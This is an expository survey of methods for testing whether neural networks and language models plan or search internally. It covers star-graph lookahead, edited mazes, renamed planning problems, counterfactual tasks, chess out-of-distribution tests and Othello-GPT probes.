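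The eight-step result also suggests that training limits how far models can look ahead. Models trained on five-step graphs did better than guessing on graphs of up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six or more steps never did. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models have more trouble discovering a method from final answers alone than carrying it out. They found that models trained to write out the path from goal to start could handle twenty steps after only about 20 training updates. When training gradually removed the written steps, even the small transformer reached six steps without writing them out, though only on graphs with two branches.

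Wrong answers can reveal more than accuracy does about how a model reaches its answers. When the fine-tuned models failed on deeper graphs, they often named a node that was on the correct branch but too far from the start. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. A model that works backward from the goal and stops too early would make this mistake, and it would score lower than a model that guesses, even though it had found the correct branch.

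The ceilings may be too low. GPT-4o had only 100 training examples for each type of graph, and Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4. The prompts also give the goal after the graph. A language model's attention reaches only earlier text, so it can't start tracing links back from the goal until it has processed all of them. The networks of Saparov and colleagues didn't have this restriction. Putting the goal first would be an easy way to test how much this matters.

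### Newer models without written reasoning

Models released after GPT-5.4 (March 2026) do much better without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 sets of problems, with no hidden reasoning. On one set, N-hop lookup, which has problems of up to ten hops, Astra got every problem right, while the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 63%.

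Astra also solved 78% of a set of chess puzzles and 70% of the problems in Tower of London, a planning puzzle, while GPT-5.5 solved 34% and 37%. But Astra solved only 31% of the sudokus. Except for N-hop lookup, these scores are averages over problems of different depths, so they don't show the depth at which accuracy drops. A tester should also keep the prompt the same length, because adding 500 meaningless counting tokens raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by 12 points, presumably by giving the model more positions at which to compute.

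Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning...*, wrote progressively longer versions of one question. The shortest version asks which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Longer versions replace Belgrade with a description, then replace part of that description with another description. Each percentage is based on 20 or 50 attempts.

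| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| By the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| By the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The extra step itself seems to cause the last drop, because Einstein's birthplace is well known and a model that knows the other facts should rarely fail for not knowing it. However, this is a single question, and 70% and 62% are too close to tell apart with so few attempts.

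Subramani suspects that Astra benefits from being a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once, giving it several chances to retrieve a fact. He says the number of steps it can compute in sequence is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, serial depth alone would not have been enough to predict the improvement.

When a model answers a question about real facts, it may have stored the connection between two facts and skipped the step between them, a problem that star graphs don't have. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoid this by fine-tuning models on invented facts and then asking questions that combine two of them. No text from earlier training can contain the combination, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the model made the connection itself.

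### Why a falling curve does not prove heuristics

A chess program that searches exactly six moves ahead will miss a win that takes seven. A network whose rules work only on short problems can produce the same curve, with high accuracy up to some depth and low accuracy beyond it.

Changing the amount of computation instead of the problem is a useful test. If a looped network runs for longer and the drop in accuracy moves to a greater depth, the network was probably using the extra steps to look further ahead. A fixed rule based on a surface feature would gain little from them. Letting a language model write before it answers is a similar test, but only if the model hasn't been trained on what to write. The models that reached twenty steps in *The Depth Ceiling* had been trained on the correct intermediate nodes. Their success shows that they could learn to follow links in writing, but not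 what they were doing when they answered directly.

The tester can also look at which problems the network gets wrong. Graphs of the same depth and size might differ in whether the correct branch has a surface feature that was common in training, such as appearing early in the list of links. If success depends on that feature, the network is probably using it. If errors depend only on depth, a limit on computation is a more likely cause.

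### Why a flat curve does not prove search

Xu and colleagues describe any score above guessing on their task as evidence of latent planning. This is reasonable if planning means computing several steps before answering, but such a score doesn't show that the model searched. A solver that walks back from the goal, as described earlier for star graphs, computes several steps without comparing any routes. The number of branches doesn't affect it, and with enough layers it works at any depth, so its accuracy stays the same as the number of lookahead steps increases.

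There is some evidence that the small transformer learned to do this. Xu and colleagues measured how much of its attention to the links went to those between the goal and the start. With three or more branches, this share was well above 1/k when the network succeeded and close to 1/k when it failed. Attention alone doesn't prove that the network used what it attended to, but the errors of the larger models fit the same explanation. Most of the fine-tuned models also did equally well at depth 3 with two branches and with ten, which fits too, because a solver working forward would have had five times as many branches to track.

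N-hop lookup has the same limitation if each item leads to exactly one other. Astra's perfect score would then show that it can follow a chain of ten links, which takes considerable computation, but not that it can choose between chains.

To require a choice, the tester must also include a fork on the path backward from the goal. In the graph with B, C and D, adding the links Y → X and X → D gives a solver working backward from G two ways to continue at D, and the one through X never leads to A. The balanced graphs of Saparov and colleagues contain such forks because their extra nodes can link into the path to the goal. In a harder version, there are two complete routes from start to goal, and the solver must give the first step of the shorter one. If both routes are long and their lengths differ by only one link, following only one of them to the end is not enough to answer.

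## Changing the structure of the problem

A tester can edit a problem that the network already solves, rather than make it deeper, and see whether the network's answer changes when it should. An edit may or may not change the right answer, and it may change the problem's appearance a lot or hardly at all. This gives four kinds of edit, and the tester can measure the network's errors on each. If the network searches, its answers should follow the problem's structure, but if it matches familiar patterns, they should follow the problem's appearance.

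### One wall near the goal

The maze on the left is the earlier one, with an upper route of eight steps and a lower route of ten. The other two mazes each have one extra wall next to the goal.

```
Original       Wall above G   Wall below G
#######        #######        #######
#.....#        #.....#        #.....#
#.###.#        #.#####        #.###.#
#S..#G#        #S..#G#        #S..#G#
#.###.#        #.###.#        #.#####
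#.###.#        #.###.#        #.###.#
#.....#        #.....#        #.....#
#######        #######        #######
Go up          Go down        Go up
```

The wall above the goal blocks the upper route, so the correct first step changes to down. That wall is seven steps from the start (S), and the squares around S are the same in all three mazes. The goal stays in the same place because moving it would test how the network handles a new objective.

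The tester can also change the appearance of the edited mazes by redrawing them with new symbols, such as "o" for a wall and "x" for an open square, and explaining the symbols in the prompt. If the network accepts only one notation, the tester has to change the appearance another way, such as by adding a large block of dead ends far from both routes.

Suppose a tester makes all four versions of 200 mazes, and a network gives these numbers of wrong answers (invented for illustration):

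| | Right answer stays the same | Right answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Looks almost the same | 6 of 200 (3%) | 124 of 200 (62%) |
| Looks very different | 50 of 200 (25%) | 58 of 200 (29%) |

The overall error rate of 30% hides the pattern. Changing the right answer adds 62 − 3 = 59 points of error with familiar symbols, but only 29 − 25 = 4 points with new ones. Those 4 points could be chance, since the standard error of each rate, √(p(1 − p)/200), is about three points. If the network couldn't handle the new structure, it should make many more errors in both notations when the answer changes. It fails mostly when the maze looks familiar, which suggests it is recalling the old answer. The tester should also check that the wrong answers in the top right cell are "up" and not steps into the dead end.

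A network that searches and can read both notations should make few errors in any cell. If it searches but reads the new symbols badly, it will make many errors across the bottom row, so errors there are weak evidence against search.

### Renamed planning problems

According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Drew McDermott introduced renamed problems to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that planning programs did not depend on a particular subject matter. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) used the same idea to test language models. Its Mystery Blocksworld replaces the names of Blocksworld's actions, objects and relations with misleading names or random strings. The prompt still gives all the rules, so the solutions are the same apart from the names, and an ordinary planning program does equally well on both versions. These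 edits belong in the bottom left cell of the table.

GPT-4 could solve about a third of the original problems and almost none of the renamed ones. It may have relied on familiar patterns, or it may have lost track of the strange names. The type of error helps to distinguish these explanations. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) renamed picking up a block to "attack" and unstacking one to "feast". A language model trained only on the usual names produced no valid plans. It tended to write actions from the original Blocksworld instead of the renamed ones, as one would expect from a learned pattern.

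Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 27 with the original names and 16 with all of them replaced. The additional failures were malformed actions, which suggest trouble with the notation, and actions that the rules did not allow at that point. The 95% intervals for the two success rates overlap slightly, but comparing the two versions of each problem would be more sensitive.

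Models that write out their reasoning do much better. In September 2024, the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of PlanBench's original Blocksworld problems (*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, 2024). *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons in hidden text before it answers, solved nearly all of those problems and many of the renamed ones. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new and much harder tasks from eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks.

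| Model | Written reasoning | Problems | Solved with original names | Solved with new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 600 Blocksworld | 35% | 0.2% (misleading), 0% (random) |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | No | 40 Blocksworld | 67.5% | 40% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 600 Blocksworld | 97.8% | 52.8% (misleading), 37.3% (random) |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 360 from eight domains | 5.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Same 360 | 43.6% | 25.8% |
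| GPT-5 | Yes | Same 360 | 56.9% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Same 360 | 68.1% | 64.2% |

The models differ in more than written reasoning, so the table doesn't isolate its effect. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote considerably more reasoning when the names were random, which suggests that it used the extra text to make up for the missing clues.

Gemini's reasoning also shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight disguised domains from their structure, for instance identifying Sokoban from boxes pushed around a grid, and never recognised the other four. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, because the number of solved tasks fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others.

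### Altered rules and altered puzzles

Changing a rule can change the right answer while the problem looks almost the same. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, the sum is 100. The highest digit is 8, so 7 + 2 gives 0 and carries 1, and 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 does the same.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered the usual conditions of eleven tasks. GPT-4 got every two-digit sum right in base 10 but only 23% in base 9. Asking it to reason step by step raised its base 9 accuracy to 39%. To check that GPT-4 had understood the instruction, Wu and colleagues also asked it for the next number after a given one in base 9, and it was right 90% of the time. In a chess task, they asked whether a four-move opening was legal, first with the normal starting position and then with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 reasoned step by step in both cases, but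 the swap reduced its accuracy from 88% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It always named the new starting squares correctly.

These results don't clearly separate recall from reasoning. GPT-4 scored 82% in base 8 without written steps, probably because base 8 is more common in its training data than base 9. With sixteen worked examples in the prompt, it reached 88% in base 9, so it could usually carry out the procedure after seeing examples. An altered task can also be harder for a reason unrelated to the ability under test. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) argues that models failed at letter analogies in a shuffled alphabet because they have trouble counting along a list.

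*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the full two-by-two design. The researchers made well-known puzzles trivial with tiny edits. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, but if the puzzle is edited to have 15 purple chameleons, the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. Models that were good at the original puzzles often failed on the edited ones. Every model did better when the edited puzzle kept its logic but had a new setting, such as football fans who switch teams. The models could therefore handle the easier logic, and at least some of their errors came from remembering the original.

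An edit can also change the answer without changing the method. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) has one set of edited mathematics problems that the original method still solves and another set on which that method fails. A model that solves the first set isn't recalling the original answers, but it may still be recalling the method.

Written reasoning often reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 149 edited versions of 25 classic puzzles. Prompting for structured thinking helped, but the models still did worse than on the originals. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the score of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model fell from 74.8% to 41.2% on questions whose rules contradicted known facts. Reasoning can even cause a model to solve the familiar problem instead of the one it was given. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a puzzle about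 permanently infertile rabbits. A model without written reasoning answered that their number stays constant, while a reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and solved the well-known puzzle about breeding rabbits.

The best-controlled comparison switches reasoning on and off in the same model. In *CTE-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4-Flash predicted the behaviour of altered software. On the 37 steps where the alteration mattered, it was right 54% of the time without reasoning and 78% with it. This test was small and preliminary. Most of the puzzle results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so later models may do better.

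### Chess positions unlike those in training

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to copy the moves of Stockfish, a chess program that searches. Given the current position, the transformer picks a move in a single forward pass. They tested it on kinds of position they had removed from the training data, such as those with three white queens. They also tested it on the starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, and on artificial boards with many white knights and rooks.

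| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with piece combinations absent from training | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The transformer had learned rules that apply beyond its training positions. However, most legal moves can be identified without looking ahead, so the agreement with Stockfish is more relevant to search. The puzzles are the best evidence because they usually have only one good move. A Chess960 starting position has at most 20 legal moves and several may be equally good, which makes the 22.7% agreement hard to interpret. The boards with many knights and rooks have, by a crude estimate, 70 legal moves, so 2% is about what random choice would give.

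Mészáros and colleagues also had the transformer play full games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of the six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last against variants of Stockfish adapted to that game. But on the website Lichess, its rating was about the same in Chess960 as in ordinary chess. They suggest that human opponents also rely on memorised openings, so Chess960 weakens both sides. A tester should therefore compare the network with something the change doesn't affect.

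The results could mean that the network's learned patterns only partly carry over to unfamiliar positions, or that it looks ahead but judges those positions badly. Changing a single piece so that the best move changes is a more precise test, because the rest of the position stays the same.

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested general language models on common positions from master games, on positions reached by random moves and on boards with randomly placed pieces. With little or no written reasoning, the models scored no better than random play on the boards with randomly placed pieces. More reasoning helped, but the relative gain per token was smaller on unfamiliar boards. However, an illegal move counts as a loss of ten pawns, the maximum, and the random player makes only legal moves.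 The models made many more illegal moves on unfamiliar boards, so part of the drop in their scores reflects trouble with the board or the rules rather than poor choices among legal moves.

### A real search with a bad evaluation

The Go program KataGo is a useful control because it is known to search. Like AlphaGo, it combines a tree search with a trained network. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo. The opponent gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The attack worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million visits per move, where a visit is one pass down the tree. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

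KataGo's developer added positions of this kind to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack still won 56% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move, although humans find the positions easy.

KataGo's errors more likely come from its network rating the ring as safe than from playing memorised patterns, though the games alone might suggest memorisation. Because of that rating, the search compares continuations using wrong scores and detects the danger too late. In a two-by-two test, this could produce many errors in the top right cell, just as recalling an old answer would.

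Mazes mostly avoid this problem because scoring a complete route only requires counting its steps. In chess and Go, the tester can include positions where a forced sequence ends the game within a few moves. A search that reaches the end of the game doesn't need to estimate who is ahead, so a bad evaluation is a less likely explanation for failure in these positions.

### Rules that survive every edit

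A network can also pass all four cells without searching. In the mazes above, it could check only whether there is a wall in the square above the goal, then go down if there is and up otherwise. This rule gives the right answer in the original maze and every edited version.

The tester can expose the rule by moving the wall. A wall on any of the seven squares between S and G on the upper route makes "down" correct, but the rule checks only the square next to the goal. If the tester uses all seven positions equally often, the rule fails in six out of seven mazes where the answer changes. A solver that traces the open route back from the goal would still pass, because each wall leaves only one route. To require a comparison, the tester can lengthen the upper route instead of closing it, similar to the forced detours that researchers have used with navigation models. If the detour adds four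 steps, the upper route takes twelve steps and the lower one takes ten.

A learned heuristic can still work after a problem's objects and actions are renamed. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often solved Blocksworld problems by first putting every block on the table, which works whatever the blocks and actions are called. The tester can rule out this strategy by choosing problems where it wastes moves and accepting only the shortest plans.

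Before testing the network, a tester can look for shortcuts in the edited problems by training a small classifier on only a few of their features, such as the squares next to the start and the goal. If the classifier predicts the right first step, the edits contain a shortcut. If it fails, there may still be a shortcut in features it did not receive, so the tester should also reserve some kinds of edit for the final test.

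## World models and local rules in Othello and navigation models

A network that compares routes or moves needs a world model. Giving it a drawing of a maze supplies much of that model, so researchers have trained networks on lists of moves alone and tested whether they form a world model from those. The best-known experiments use the board game Othello. They are good evidence about world models. Predicting a legal Othello move doesn't require planning, though some people also take the experiments as evidence of it.

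### Othello from lists of moves

An Othello board has eight rows (A to H) and eight columns (1 to 8). The game starts with four discs in the centre. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The enclosed discs then change colour. The diagrams show the middle of the board, with X for black and O for white.

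```
Start            After black plays C5
   3 4 5 6          3 4 5 6
C  . . . .       C  . . X .
D  . X O .       D  . X X .
E  . O X .       E  . O X .
F  . . . .       F  . . . .
```

White can now play C4, C6 or E6. A record of this game contains only "C5". It doesn't show the colour of the disc played, which disc changed colour or which squares are now legal.

In 2021, Shubham Toshniwal and three co-authors found that language models trained on chess moves learned to predict legal ones. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess, though it still has far too many possible games for a network to memorise. They trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict each move from the moves before it. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 112,000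 championship games.

The first version's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was 0.02%.

In the random games, every legal move is equally likely, so the best possible prediction gives each the same probability. In the position above, C4, C6 and E6 should each get one third. This prediction depends on the current board and the rules, not on what happens later in the game.

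### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares in every layer of the network, not much better than on an untrained network. A two-layer probe misclassified only 1.7% in the network's best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

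They then picked a square, adjusted the activations until the probe's output for it changed to the other colour, and repeated this in the later layers. If the network uses the board that the probe reads, its predictions should now fit the edited board. In 1,000 test positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both missing and extra moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06. Nothing like those boards had occurred in training, so stored answers are an unlikely explanation.

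A two-layer probe can do some computation itself, so, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the probe might have computed the board state instead of the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely settled this by labelling discs according to whether they belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe got up to 99.6% of squares right.

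The reason is a small piece of algebra. Let m be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour c, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m × t

If the network stores m, a linear probe can read m but can't multiply it by t to get the colour. The earlier linear probes failed because of their labels, even though the network did represent the board.

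Editing also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues just added a vector to the activations x,

x′ = x + αv

where v is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square and α sets the strength. This left 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the earlier method. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, later compared such probes with what the list of moves gives away by itself, and the Othello result held up, most clearly with the relative labels.

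Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the thirtieth move, the network often computed all the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the whole board. Few squares are empty late in the game, and each is more likely to be legal, so a simpler rule may be enough to find the legal moves. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions at this stage, which suggests that the network uses both the board and a simpler rule.

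In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models of different designs, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. The researchers then looked for linear maps that turn one model's activations into another's. After mapping, the activations had cosine similarities of 69% to 97%, where 100% means they point in the same direction.

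They consider this stronger evidence of a board representation than the earlier probes. However, the models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still predicted illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time. Models trained on the same games develop similar activations, but these might reflect the board or something simpler, such as which squares already have a disc.

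Yuan and Søgaard also had the models produce two moves in a row to test longer-term planning. Error rates for models trained on all the random games rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. But to make a legal second move, a model only has to update the board once and doesn't have to compare possible continuations.

### Many small rules

The probes show that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not how the network computes it. The network has only eight layers, too few to begin with the starting position and apply up to 60 moves one at a time. It also can't compute the board for move 21 by updating the finished board for move 20, because the finished board appears only in a late layer, and the early layers for move 21 don't have access to it.

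Working out which squares are occupied is easy, because a square is occupied once its name appears in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues could read this from the activations with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention step. Working out the discs' colours is harder, since any disc may have been flipped several times.

Researchers who examined Othello-GPT's neurons (the individual units of its MLPs) in 2024 concluded that it probably works out the colours with a large collection of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives one example. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved. In the table, P is that player and Q is the opponent.

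| B4, C4, D4 before the move | Correct result | What the rule gives |
|---|---|---|
| Q, Q, P | P, P, P | P, P, P |
| Q, P, Q | P, P, Q | P, P, P (wrong about D4) |
| P, Q, Q | P, Q, Q | P, P, P (wrong about C4 and D4) |

In the last row, A4 captures nothing in this column and is legal because of a line in another direction.

Other rules can correct such mistakes. Suppose this rule adds two points in favour of P at D4, while another, "if C4 already belonged to P, leave D4 alone", adds three points in favour of Q. (The second rule and the points are invented for illustration.) In the second row of the table, the total then correctly favours Q. All components add to the same residual stream, so the network can combine many rules this way, though none of them keeps track of the whole board. The 2024 researchers saw signs of this in the network's estimate for a square, which often went back and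 forth from layer to layer before it settled.

Other neurons use the board to find legal moves. For example, C5 is legal if it is empty, D5 is the opponent's and E5 is the player's own. A corner has 18 such patterns, because there are three directions and a move can capture one to six discs in each. The 2024 researchers found neurons that each detect a few of these patterns for one square. In three layers, such neurons covered about three quarters of all the patterns almost perfectly. A complete list of patterns would be exact, because it would be Othello's rule for legal moves written out square by square. The rules that compute the board are less exact, and the researchers couldn't exclude the possibility that a single compact procedure works alongside them.

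Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move, to predict the neuron's activity. Each prediction could use at most four questions. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when they replaced such neurons with the outputs of the trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

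In a more precise test, they removed only the neurons that detect one pattern for a square. Outside the middle of the board, the probability of moving there fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern made it legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but in two thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also support it. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 don't fit a short rule, and four questions aren't enough to check whether a move captures a line of three discs, because that involves five squares.

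Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that linear probes can also separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of illegal move, such as playing on an occupied square. They left open whether the network uses this information.

The local rules are consistent with the probe results, since the network probably uses these rules to compute the board state that the probes read. But that board state may be less accurate in unusual games, because rules that correct each other's mistakes in familiar positions may fail to do so in unfamiliar ones.

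### Histories that lead to the same state

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, developed a test that uses only a model's outputs. They first showed why counting legal predictions isn't enough. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, until every column is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board, yet it predicts a legal move for more than 99% of boards.

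Their two-part test treats the domain as a state machine. The machine has a finite number of states, and its rules determine which tokens are valid in each state and which state comes next. For taxi directions in Manhattan, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination, and the tokens are compass directions.

The first part checks whether the model merges histories that lead to the same state:

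1. Pick a state and two histories that lead to it. On a regular grid, north then east leads to the same corner as east then north.
2. Let the model continue the first history 30 times.
3. Check whether it accepts the same continuations after the second history, which means giving every token in them a probability above 1%.
4. Score 1 if it accepts them all and 0 if it rejects any. The average over many states is the compression score.

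The second part checks whether the model keeps different states apart. Two corners may both allow a turn east, but perhaps only one of them then allows a turn north. "East, north" distinguishes them, while the next turn alone does not. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are valid from the first state but not from the second. Let M₁ and M₂ be the sets of continuations that the model accepts after a history leading to each state. Then

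distinction recall = |B ∩ (M₁ \ M₂)| / |B|

which is the share of B that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Distinction precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that really do distinguish the two states.

### Taxi routes and detours

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. All three chose a valid next turn almost 100% of the time.

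| | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 1% random detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 10% random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes with 75% random detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

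The first model seems to plan very well. When the start and destination hadn't appeared together in training, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe could also read the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time. But its compression score was only 0.10, so it usually accepted different continuations after different routes to the same intersection.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would need flyovers. A map drawn from correct routes with the same rate of random errors was much closer to the real one, so random errors don't explain these streets.

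To create detours, the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with other valid turns, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The shortest routes used in training averaged about 40 directions. If each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, about a third of routes that long would contain at least one. About a third of the first model's routes failed at that rate, so it seems to have recovered from very few detours.

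The distinction scores are harder to interpret. A program with a perfect map that always takes the shortest route would give other valid turns almost no probability. The test would count those turns as rejected, so the program would have low recall. Its compression score would still be perfect, because it would continue the same way from a given corner regardless of how it got there. The compression scores and the detours are therefore better evidence that the first two models lacked a coherent map.

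The detour results are weaker evidence about search. A model that searches but has lost track of its position will also fail, and the model trained on shortest routes had no wrong turns in its training data. The random-walk model recovered from most detours, but any valid route to the destination counted as a success, however roundabout. A test for search would have to require the shortest route from the end of the detour.

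Vafa and colleagues also tested the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games had a compression score of 0.98 and distinction scores of at least 0.99. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, with a distinction precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.27. When they replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the random-game version still completed 97% of games without an illegal move, while the championship version completed only 5%.

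They conclude that models recover more of a domain's structure from random data. Variety probably helps, since random games reach more kinds of position. But the random data sets were also much larger, with 20 million Othello games against about 112,000 and 91 million taxi routes against 2.9 million. The 1% threshold also favors models trained on random games, which give every legal move about the same probability, usually well above 1%. A model of expert play may give many legal moves a probability close to 1%, and a single token falling from 1.1% to 0.9% is enough to reduce the score to zero.

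### Orbits and new tasks

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models apply what they have learned to a new task. They fine-tuned each model on small sets of examples whose answers depend only on the state, then looked at its answers for other inputs. A model that has learned the state should give the same answer to inputs that share a state, and often different answers to inputs that don't.

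One of their models predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. After the model was fine-tuned to predict this force, its answers didn't follow the law. The formulas that best fitted them made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. In one sample, the fitted force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

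The Othello results suggest how a model can predict so well and still fail at this. Models fine-tuned to write out the whole board often made mistakes, but the legal moves on the incorrect board were frequently the same as on the real one. The models had recovered enough of the board to predict legal moves, which was all their original training required.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed part of the orbit result to how the coordinates were encoded. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 tokens, so the model had to learn which tokens represented nearby values. They used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training and varied the number of past positions the model was given. With two positions, a linear probe could recover the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit). With 100 positions, the probe recovered the force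 less well (about 0.9) but could recover the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (0.998), and the model's predictions were more accurate. A model that fails a test for one description of the world may therefore have learned another that suits its training task better.

### Having a world model and searching with it

The Othello-GPT trained on random games accurately represents the current board, but looking ahead wouldn't improve its predictions because every legal move is an equally good answer. Representing the current state is therefore not sufficient for search.

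It is less clear whether the network trained on championship games searches, because experts choose moves by thinking about what will follow. But the network only has to predict those moves, and the players may have done all the searching. The network's rate of legal moves doesn't show whether it searches.

Search doesn't require an accurate and complete representation of the present state either, because it can run on a faulty or partial model. A route finder with a bad map can compare several routes and still choose one that includes a street that doesn't exist. It could also store the same corner twice, once for each way of reaching it, and fail the compression test even though it searches from both copies. An Othello program looking for a way to capture a particular disc might track only the lines that pass through it, so a probe for the whole board would fail.

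A good model of consequences helps only if it is used properly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), AI agents could use a separate world model as a tool. In one comparison, access to it lowered GPT-4o's average score from 0.40 to 0.36. Agents generally did worse when instructed to use the tool than when left to choose.

A tester looking for search should therefore choose a task whose answer depends on comparing possible futures, then check whether the network represents those futures. Chess networks trained to pick strong moves are more suitable than Othello-GPT, and researchers have found information about future moves inside one. Othello could also work if someone trained a network to win and looked inside it for the boards that would follow from moves it did not play.

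## Changing the goal

A tester can also change the goal while keeping the problem the same. A network that searches can immediately apply its knowledge of the consequences of actions to the new goal. A stored policy, meaning a learned rule for what to do in each situation, has the old goal built in, so it should keep choosing actions that suit that goal.

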